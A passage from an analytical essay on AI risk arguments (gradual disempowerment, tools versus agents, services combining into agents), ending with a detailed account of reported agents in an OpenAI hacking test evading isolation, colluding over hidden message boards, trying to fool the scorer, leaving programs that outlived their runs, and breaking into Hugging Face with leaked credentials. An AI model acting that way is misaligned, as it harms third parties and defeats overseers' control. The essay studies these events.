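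A government could solve this problem by making every farm save water. Prices would rise by a few percent, and no farm would lose business by obeying. Governments have long imposed rules like this on human-run firms, so competition between firms would produce a catastrophe only if the government also failed. That is more likely if its inspectors can't follow the transactions without the firms' own software, if the farms pay most of its taxes while the residents have no wages to tax, and if the firms can threaten to move to a region with weaker rules. Kulveit's argument is largely about why these conditions might occur together.

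*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) takes a similar scenario much further. Firms buy software that advises managers and then replaces them, because firms that refuse fall behind. The automated firms trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without outside input. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Regulators struggle to prove harm, because goods have never been so cheap. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up the farmland, water or oxygen that people need.

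Critch tells the story several times with different details. Firms automate management before engineering in one version and after it in another, and banks either fall behind or automate themselves. The ending is the same, because competitive pressure rewards whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, account for these processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

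The concept is useful for deciding where to intervene. If one firm were shut down, another would take its place, whereas an agreement to reduce the pressure could affect all of them. But the stories' shared ending is weak evidence, because Critch chose it. The stories also include ordinary misalignment. He describes the firms' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters tuned by training for productive business. In the fastest version, automated organisations time leaks of true information to gain bargaining power, and armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to cooperate. Systems that did this on their own initiative would be seeking power in the sense that worries Carlsmith.

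### Would obedient advisers raise the alarm?

Christiano objected to Critch that a firm whose AI served its shareholders could automate fully, trade quickly and produce as much as its rivals, and would still have no reason to spend the proceeds on something its shareholders didn't want. He argued that if the whole economy were heading towards disaster, an aligned chief executive would explain the problem to the board.

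Critch replied that the board might already have given up those meetings. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The directors find that this slows the company down, so they tell it to check less often, even after it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to agree. Christiano answered that it is a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy while drifting further from what the board wants, and that a system is certainly misaligned if it knows its actions will kill the directors.

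Christiano is right about the executive that knows where it is heading and carries on, but the systems in the bread chain hide nothing and stop whenever their owners tell them to. Still, a warning that reaches everyone also makes agreement easier. In the same exchange, Carl Shulman argued that a few leading powers, such as the United States and China, could force a slowdown. They already regulate companies and fight wars over much less than extinction. If honest AI advisers told these countries' leaders that unrestrained competition would kill them, the leaders would have a strong motive to stop it and few other parties to bargain with. Shulman thought that good alignment between each system and its user would basically block Critch's scenarios.

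Shulman had made a related point about Christiano's earlier scenario. He thought a partly automated, partly misguided world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. If people had lost the power to do this, he thought they would soon lose nearly all control.

Another objection is that firms would gain little by neglecting people. Suppose the average investor saves 99% and someone who spends more on human needs saves 95%. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If the percentages apply to income from investments, the fall is nearer a third. Either way, people could pay for their needs for a very long time before competition ruined them. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting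 people was tiny, but he expected the early advantage of ignoring them to be larger, since rivals might copy whichever culture was growing fastest.

The calculation also assumes that people own investments. Many own almost nothing, and without wages they would depend on tax-funded transfers from a state that no longer needed them. Owners might then do very well while most people lost their influence. That would be terrible for most people, but some humans would still be in charge, so it better supports a prediction of concentrated power than one of universal disempowerment. Several critics of Kulveit's argument find the danger of concentrated power more convincing.

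Kulveit and his co-authors have a better answer to the question about advisers, which is that most AI will obey the governments and companies that build and run it, and their interests already match people's less closely than they seem to. An ordinary citizen might have one modest adviser while the state had tens of thousands of better ones arguing its side. The citizen's adviser might also be honest about the problem but unable to help much, for instance if the only effective remedy was a reform that the government had made it illegal to organise. In these cases, AI's obedience to institutions helps keep people from correcting those institutions.

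*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might manage difficult problems better and so give them more control over their situation. This is a fair criticism of any version of the argument that treats every delegated decision as a loss. A patient who takes a good doctor's advice keeps control of her treatment if she can change doctors. Citizens would similarly need to be able to take decisions back, and the bread chain shows how they might lose that ability without anyone refusing an order.

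The same essay suggests that people can deal with these problems as they emerge, and estimates that a catastrophe of this kind is about ten times less likely than one from misalignment or extreme concentration of power. Jedlička raises similar doubts on sociological grounds, objecting that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. In these scenarios society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although industrial change has often provoked conflict. People also react to what they believe is coming, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it. He therefore expects a major upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before AI reaches the capabilities that people fear.

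Jedlička's argument suggests that people would probably resist a gradual loss of control, but they could fail. Strikes and tax revolts worked in the past partly because employers and rulers needed the people who took part, and AI might remove that need. His list of social mechanisms also includes lock-in, which could make a bad arrangement permanent. His emphasis on anticipation is more hopeful, because people who expect to lose their leverage can use it beforehand, for example to win a legal share of AI's profits. But a slow drift may give them less warning than a visible failure. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed break-ins and breaches of its rules, while a falling share of national income is seldom marked by such distinct events.

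Honest, obedient AI advisers would probably prevent a loss of control that nobody notices until too late, but they would do less about one that most people notice when they have already lost the means to make anyone listen.

### One user or many

Carlsmith would feel much safer in a world where each system reliably obeyed its own user. That is consistent with his six premises, which concern systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Critch thinks the main risk comes from how many users and many systems interact. In 2021, he estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would, in a race this century, gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He estimated at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

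Critch and Krueger had argued that a world with one user and one powerful system wouldn't last. Outsiders would demand a share of control, the system's creators would disagree about how to use it, and the owner could sell copies while rivals built their own. Critch later added that companies will release systems once the systems are reliable enough to help their own users compete. Keeping everyone else safe would require a higher standard, which no single company has enough reason to meet.

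The disagreement is easier to see with some invented numbers. Let F mean that single-user alignment fails, let a be the chance of catastrophe if it does, and let b be the chance of catastrophe if it succeeds:

P(catastrophe) = P(F) × a + P(not F) × b

Suppose two people both set P(F) and a at 30%. One thinks obedient systems would nearly solve the problem and sets b at 2%, for a total of 10.4%. The other sets b at 15%, for a total of 19.5%. If researchers made single-user alignment certain to succeed, the first person's estimate would fall by about four-fifths, to 2%, and the second person's by less than a quarter, to 15%.

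This helps explain why Critch wanted more new researchers to study bargaining and cooperation. He also expected companies to work on obedience anyway, since disobedient products are bad for business. Christiano thought that obedience remained the most productive problem to work on, and that coordination among aligned systems would be much like coordination among people. Aligned systems could also help design treaties and ways to enforce them. This help would be most useful before competition has committed everyone to a course of action, so part of the dispute is about timing. On the evidence available, Carlsmith's side has the better case about extinction, because nobody has shown in detail why states with honest advisers would let it happen, but Critch's side has a stronger case about the loss of influence, because some of the people who would have to prevent it can benefit from it.

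### Institutions out of alignment with people

All of this resembles misalignment, but between institutions and people instead of between machines and their designers. A company that pursues sales at its customers' expense is like an AI system that pursues a flawed measure, and both may look successful until the damage is done.

But Carlsmith's definition concerns unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives. Nobody designed the economy as a whole, so its behaviour can't depart from a designer's intention, and competing users can drain a river without any of them aiming to. The premises of the misalignment argument don't apply either. Evidence that training produces bad objectives is irrelevant to whether a state will listen to citizens whose work it doesn't need. The concept of misalignment might apply to a firm or ministry whose parts together pursued a stable goal and worked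 around attempts to change it, but that depends on whether groups can be agents.

Otherwise, calling institutions misaligned changes the subject. Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, and a reason to fear transformative AI even if AI never develops objectives of its own. Someone who finds the argument convincing should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe but not change P(A|T), the chance that a transformed world contains strategic planners. The remedies also differ. An engineer could test every system in the bread chain and correctly find that each one obeys its owner, but a law would still be needed to protect the river.

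## Will the most useful systems be agents?

The flour mill in the bread chain could have used AI only to advise the managers in charge of bidding. It handed the bidding to software because the supermarket allowed ten minutes and the managers needed two days. Many people who worry about misalignment expect the same choice across the economy. They grant that tools could transform the world, but add the premise that people will build agents anyway because agents will be more useful. If they are right, P(A|T), the chance that a transformed world contains strategic planners, is high for reasons that don't depend on how transformative AI is defined.

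### Carlsmith's three reasons

Carlsmith thinks planning will be useful because much valuable work requires achieving a particular result in an unfamiliar situation. A company can't launch a product a thousand times to find the right price, so it needs a model of how customers will respond. Running experiments, winning a military campaign and managing a budget are similar, as are many smaller jobs within them. Strategic awareness helps too, since a system that negotiates for a firm needs to know who can approve a deal. Even a system that only makes forecasts might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

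His next reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to develop. Most useful tasks have little training data, so developers may prefer one system that can learn new tasks from a few examples. The best way to build one might be to train a planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job. Developers will also find it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic position when much of its training text comes from the internet.

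Planning might also arise without anyone asking for it. If planning helps a system predict text, strong enough training on prediction could produce it, and the developers might not be able to tell. A system could similarly work out strategically important facts from data that looked harmless.

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness and writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that planners had no special advantage at the tasks people care about. The by-product argument also partly depends on usefulness, because training tends to produce planning only where planning improves the results.

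He also lists considerations on the other side. Specialisation is useful in many settings, such as factories, and a system that does one job may need little planning or knowledge of the wider world. The AI of 2021 mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might have been evidence of what would matter economically. Developers might avoid building planners because they are risky, or because planning may accompany whatever makes a system's own welfare matter morally.

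The clue from 2021 is outdated, since the leading developers now sell agents. A developer can shelve a particular model because of its risks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released a successor within a few months. Specialisation is still a serious consideration, although a company can now get a specialised system by giving a general model narrow instructions.

Carlsmith warns against assuming that AI must plan wherever people do, and his warning applies to the usefulness argument. He thinks such assumptions have a poor record. Animals can seem to plan when they don't. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, for example, but they may only be following an instinct. To show that a job needs a planner, one has to find out how well systems that don't plan can do it.

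### Why agents might outcompete tools

Gwern makes a stronger claim, that agents will be better than tools both at acting and at thinking. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

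If a human accounts for a fraction h of the time a task takes, speeding up the rest can't make the whole task more than 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so speeding up the program can at most double the speed of those decisions while the overseer remains.

Human input may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves they suggested. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

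Another of his examples falls between a tool and an agent. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher said the change was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Users still chose from a list of videos, but the system now selected the list partly for how it would change their behaviour. A company can therefore make a product more like an agent without changing how it looks.

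Gwern's argument about thinking is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical starts to harm cells, to within a thousandth of the possible range. A program that learns from randomly chosen doses needs roughly 1,000 tests. A program that chooses each dose after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about ten. For an error of ε, the first program needs roughly 1/ε tests and the second roughly log₂(1/ε).

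Some tasks may be almost impossible to learn without acting. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the collection would have no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

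Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. He acknowledges that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train.

The economic argument is the better of the two, because it concerns systems that act in the world. The argument about learning relies on a very broad idea of agency. Gwern counts attention, which lets a neural network give some parts of its input more weight than others, as a form of agency. Translation programs use attention, but weighing one word more heavily than another doesn't require an objective about the world. The dose-finding program chooses experiments, but only to find a number. These examples show that making choices helps a system learn,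 but they don't show that the best systems will plan in Carlsmith's sense.

Language models also acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing text. One could regard an agent built from such a model as a very large tool with a thin layer of agency on top. That description was more accurate a few years ago, before developers also began training the models extensively by trial and error on tasks a computer can grade.

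### When a tool's search finds a dangerous plan

Bostrom raised a different problem for tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes at length. A programmer might specify what counts as a solution and leave the software to find one. If its search methods were powerful enough, the software might begin by planning the search, including where to look, what data to collect and how to use its computers. One possible plan would start with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt, because that would improve the chance of finding a solution in time. If the software carried out the plan, the result could be a catastrophe even though nobody had set out to build an agent. Bostrom concluded that when a tool needs such powerful search, it would be better to design an agent deliberately, so that programmers could see more easily which criteria determine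 its output.

Software can find and carry out a plan to acquire computers only if its search covers actions in the outside world and it is able to take those actions. A tool that searches chemical mixtures for a better battery can't find such a plan, because it considers only mixtures. A system that searches everything its owner could do to get a better battery might find one. Once developers connect that system to a browser and a cloud account, it may also be able to act on the plan.

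People might carry out a tool's dangerous plan themselves. *Tools versus agents* points out that the plan would consist of steps like running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, not an open recommendation to kill everyone, so the people judging it would depend on the tool's own summary. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool is one of its owner's best resources, so the most effective plan may be to let the tool act. This advice could be honest, as when a delivery firm asks how to save time and learns that it should stop checking every route.

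To address the worry that a tool would manipulate its users, Drexler suggests that developers could optimise its advice for the value of the outcome if the client accepts it, regardless of how likely acceptance is. Let q be the chance that a client accepts some advice, and V the value of the outcome if they do. Optimising for results means maximising q × V, which rewards persuasive advice, whereas optimising for V alone does not. Suppose a sound plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while a flattering plan is worth 6 and has a 95% chance. A system optimised for results would offer the flattering plan, because its expected value is 5.7 and the sound plan's is 5. A system optimised for V would offer the sound plan.

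This removes the incentive to manipulate the client, but a harmful plan can still score well if V leaves out something important. Drexler also expects competition to favour appealing advice over good advice, as it already does in the news business.

### What a person's approval costs

Drexler accepts that speed will push people to give up control of some decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, but he thinks strategy is different. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader with very little time could choose among them by instinct. A strategy chosen slowly can also include fast action. American officials have planned and revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

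He argues similarly that people who take part in each step of AI research may slow it down, but people who set its objectives or watch for danger can do so from outside the process. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

Amdahl's law shows when Gwern is likely to be right. Suppose a drug programme takes 52 weeks, and people spend two of them making the main decisions. If AI does the other fifty weeks' work ten times faster, the programme takes seven weeks, and leaving people out would save two. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the programme takes two and a half weeks, and leaving people out would cut it to half a week. As Gwern argues, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. But some work can't be sped up. If the cells need eight weeks to grow whatever the AI does, the programme takes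 about ten and a half weeks, and leaving people out saves less than a fifth of that time.

So people may well keep the main decisions in medicine and engineering, where experiments and construction take time, and lose them sooner in software and finance. But Drexler's reply defends human direction, and people can direct many AI systems that make their own plans. A system may plan and carry out weeks of work between the research director's decisions. His reply also assumes that people will consider the options properly. The share of code that people review is falling, which is a reason to doubt that they always will.

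### What the task-length measurements show

The best-known evidence about long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that can be written as:

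P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's horizon and b determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is 50% when t equals H. The paper gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes, and finds that the horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR later estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

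The trend is much more certain than any one of these figures. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5's horizon a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A later analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though reductions anywhere from zero to 60% are also possible.

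A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human times are those of someone new to a project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's researchers found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Agents also do worse when a task is messy, or when the scoring considers the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

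Still, the measurements bear directly on Carlsmith's first reason. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only given the earlier repairs. To do this well, an agent has to keep adjusting its approach to reach a result, and developers have become much better at building agents that can do so.

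METR runs each model as an agent, with software that gives it tools and lets it take many steps. METR's measurements don't compare that agent with a person who uses the same model only for advice, so they can't show that the work requires an agent.

METR's time-horizon results provide even less evidence that AI systems have standing objectives, which persist when nobody has given the system a task. Each run starts when METR assigns a task and stops at a fixed limit on time or text. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require standing objectives either. An agent that spends a day repairing a program and then stops is closer to one of Drexler's bounded services than to the system that develops a drug using its own strategy. Longer horizons might not change this. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so it can't say whether a three-year horizon would mean doing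 a job for three years alone or with the usual feedback from a manager.

### Who wants agents, and for what

Some of the evidence that companies want agents comes from AI developers. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, which suggests heavy use, though Anthropic is reporting on its own product. The figure doesn't measure how much Claude decided. It would include code from a programmer who describes every function for Claude to write, as well as code from one who gives Claude a goal in the morning and reads the result in the evening.

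In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This looks much like the arrangement Drexler describes, in which AI does more and more of the work and people choose its direction, though the intern probably has to plan.

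*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about their own work fit this. The same page argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. o1 took initiative nobody asked for, which fits Carlsmith's third reason. But it was trying to complete its assigned task, so the case is weak evidence for an objective that would outlast the task.

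It helps to estimate these two things separately. Let L mean that transformative AI includes systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and let O mean that some of those systems have standing objectives. Then:

P(O|T) = P(L|T) × P(O|L,T)

Suppose someone had put the two terms on the right at 0.6 and 0.3, for a product of 0.18. If the recent evidence raises the first term to 0.9, the product rises to 0.27. Raising it much further would require evidence about the second term, and sales of coding agents provide little of that. Such evidence might come from jobs that never end. A bank that wants an agent to keep its network secure, or a fund that wants one to manage its investments indefinitely, has a reason to want the agent's objective to persist from one task to the next. These customers would be asking for something much closer to what misalignment arguments describe.

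### A fair comparison of tools and agents

An experiment could do a lot to settle the dispute over usefulness. Researchers could give several teams the same model and the same month-long project, such as moving a hospital's records to a new program. Some teams would use the model only for answers and drafts. Others would let it act but make the main decisions themselves, and the rest would give it the goal and let it work alone. The researchers would compare cost, speed and quality, and count the hours people spent writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its work. METR notes that its time horizons can't be converted into a speed-up without such information.

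The researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improved, because the positions differ most on the trend. Gwern's argument implies that teams using the model as a tool would fall further behind over time. Drexler's implies that teams who made the main decisions themselves would stay close to those who let the model work on its own, except where the work required very fast choices. If the tool-only teams kept pace on long projects, that would remove Carlsmith's main reason for expecting planners.

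Markets provide a rougher version of the same test. If customers kept using tool-only products for work that agents could also do at similar prices, that would count against the bridging premise. Regulation complicates the comparison. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge of prescriptions because the law requires it, even if an agent would do better.

If tools proved as useful as agents, that would not settle whether planning arises as a by-product of training. A product that only answers questions might match agents because it had learned to plan internally, and Carlsmith would count that as evidence for his view. Researchers would also have to test the successful tools for planning, for example by changing the consequences of a good answer and checking whether the tool's answers changed in ways that its instructions didn't explain.

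## Can many separate services act as one agent?

Customers who prefer tools to agents might still end up with an agent, because several services that don't plan individually might plan in combination if they worked together closely enough. P(A|T), the chance that a transformed world contains strategic planners, would then be higher than anyone could tell by testing the services separately. The firms in the bread chain drained a river although nothing aimed to drain it, whereas a collection of services that formed an agent would have an objective and choose means to reach it.

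### A company strategy made by parts

Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One AI system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. None of the four individually pursues the goal of raising earnings in ways the judges would accept, but the combined system does.

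Suppose the company sells bottled water, and the city is about to close the spring that supplies it. The forecasting system predicts a large loss. The next system generates several hundred plans, and those that keep the spring open score best, so the company's software hires a lobbyist. If the city bans lobbying, the software finds another way to keep the spring open. The software as a whole is protecting a resource, although one part only makes forecasts and another only writes plans.

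The whole can also have a fault that none of the parts has. The third system predicts what the judges would say, so it will pass an illegal plan if the judges wouldn't notice that the plan is illegal. Its prediction would be correct, and an engineer who tested each system separately would find no fault in any of the four.

Carlsmith emphasises that the company in his example deliberately built a planner from separate parts. He also thinks that parts might interact in complicated ways and produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, but he doesn't give an example. One advantage of using parts is that people can do some of the jobs. The company could ask a real panel instead of predicting its verdict, though this would help only if the panel's decisions limited what the other systems did.

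### Why services need not add up to an agent

Drexler denied that a large set of AI services is equivalent to a single agent with a utility function (a score for each outcome). Even if every service had such a function, he argued, there would be no canonical way to add them up. Suppose one service scores building a factory at 10 and opening a shop at 4, while another scores the factory at 0 and the shop at 5. The factory wins 10 to 9. But utility has no natural unit, so doubling the second service's scores to 0 and 10 would express its preferences equally well, and the shop would then win 14 to 10.

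He also pointed out that services can work against one another to the client's benefit, as when one proposes actions and another criticises them. Developers can also prevent some kinds of collusion by using programs that compute fixed functions, since these can't negotiate or adapt their behaviour to suit another system's purposes.

This is a good answer to the claim that a set of services must behave as one agent, but it doesn't show that they can't. The water company doesn't need a canonical sum, because its designers have chosen a rule that ranks plans by predicted earnings and eliminates some based on the predicted verdict. Criticism between the parts doesn't stop the whole from planning either, and probably improves its plans.

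Human organisations combine rivals in the same way. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. In List's later formulation, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A government can meet all three conditions even if its ministers are rivals.

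List and Pettit also explain why majority voting may not be enough to make a group coherent. Suppose a city asks three AI reviewers about a proposed bridge, and its rule is to build it if and only if it is safe and affordable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should the city build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
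| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the city follows the majority on every question, it accepts that the bridge is safe and affordable but refuses to build it, which breaks its own rule. It could instead vote only on safety and cost, and work out the decision from those results. That would be consistent, but the city would build a bridge that two of its three reviewers opposed. So a group can act on a view that most of its members reject, provided it has a procedure for reaching that view. Services that only trade with one another, without such a procedure, are more like a market than an agent.

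Separate services can form an agent but don't have to, so the dispute is about how likely they are to do so. People will probably build some of these agents on purpose, because a company that wants an automated strategist may not care whether it consists of one program or many. It is harder to say how often services would combine into an agent without anyone intending it.

### Ability without a single system

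Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general ability may appear in groups of agents with complementary skills before any single system has it. They call this "patchwork AGI". Most safety research focuses on individual systems and could miss abilities that only the group has, so they propose controlled markets in which agents deal with one another under rules for auditing, reputation and oversight.

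The idea resembles Drexler's comprehensive services, except that the parts are agents. But general ability alone doesn't make a group an agent. The world economy, for example, can produce almost anything people know how to make but has no overall plan. A patchwork would be a strategic planner only if it also had something like a common objective and a way to act on it. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents seemed to develop both.

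### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Some tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

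METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realised that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. It asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running the check and the right answer would have been enough to pass.

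The agents divided up much of the work. The one that had started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents appointed owners for shared files and allowed one another to veto risky steps. They also ran experiments that no agent could have run alone. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it never sees how the scorer treats that work. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the message board once scoring began.

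The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, grew out of these projects. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day it found a way to make the company's servers disclose files, and another agent ran its own code on them. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. They gained access to private database records and code. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

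METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but most agents in the sample showed an interest in both. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and none that tried to alert a person.

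These agents could already plan, and many ran for days, so they were not much like Drexler's bounded services. The incident is therefore better evidence that planners can combine without being asked than that forecasting tools would. The conditions were also unusual. In later tests, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

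### Was it a group agent?

OpenAI calls the participants an "agent collective", and in some ways they resemble List and Pettit's groups. They kept a shared record of what they thought was true, had a shared aim and assigned work to achieve it. Projects continued after the agents that began them had stopped. Some agents gave up their own chances for the others. One hesitated to end its run for an experiment because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after other agents urged it to.

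But the group was loosely organized. The main coordinator sent only about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and METR classified only 25 of the 100 agents in its sample as having joined the attack partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. The agents never made a collective decision to attack Hugging Face in the way a company's board would by voting. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a plan. The agent that had first proposed reporting on the scorer deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have kept it from passing. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and warns that the AI agents' summaries may exaggerate how well the participants coordinated.

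If even a loose group of services counts as an agent, limiting each service's task would protect people less than Drexler hoped. A service might finish its job in two minutes and leave notes that another service picks up, so an objective could persist in the shared notes across thousands of short jobs. Inspectors would have to examine the notes as well as the services. They could also remove the main coordinator and see whether another took over its projects.

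### Did copies of one model simply think alike?

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They may have acted together partly because they reasoned alike. Other agents had started a message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about the earlier one. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Agents often understood very cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests this may be because similar models were working on similar tasks.

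Training probably contributed. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. OpenAI found that some models had learned during training to improvise other channels when they didn't have the tool, and that training then reinforced the habit.

The agents had to communicate to share credentials and run experiments for one another, so similar reasoning can't fully explain their cooperation, but it may explain why they cooperated so easily. If so, services from a hundred companies would be more likely to act as one agent when they all ran on the same two or three models.

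Copies of one model would also be worse at criticising one another. Suppose five services check a plan, and each has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. METR ran into this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, because the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. A copy of Sol suggested that this was less worrying than it looked, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

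Copies can still disagree when they have different roles. One agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

### Or did they share a problem?

A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, offers the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do that. On this reading, the task was to get a passing score by any means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks OpenAI had assigned.

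Participation on the message board supports this explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. Agents that could solve their tasks had much less reason to look for help.

The explanation works less well for agents that took risks for no benefit to themselves. Some reasoned that they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to fail them. Others described their help as altruistic, and 21 of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined the attack at least partly to help their peers or the group.

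Even if a shared problem was the main cause, services with unrelated jobs could still have reason to combine. The agents in ExploitGym had many different programs to attack but shared a scorer. Similarly, a handful of automated auditors might check the services in a transformed economy. A service that designs bridges and one that prices insurance could then both gain from learning what the same auditor fails to check.

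Using several independent auditors would weaken that shared interest. Preventing the services from communicating would also help, but may be hard. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, and on 6 July it erased an earlier message board by replacing the shared software store. The agents built the new one two days later.

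## Does planning lead to power-seeking?

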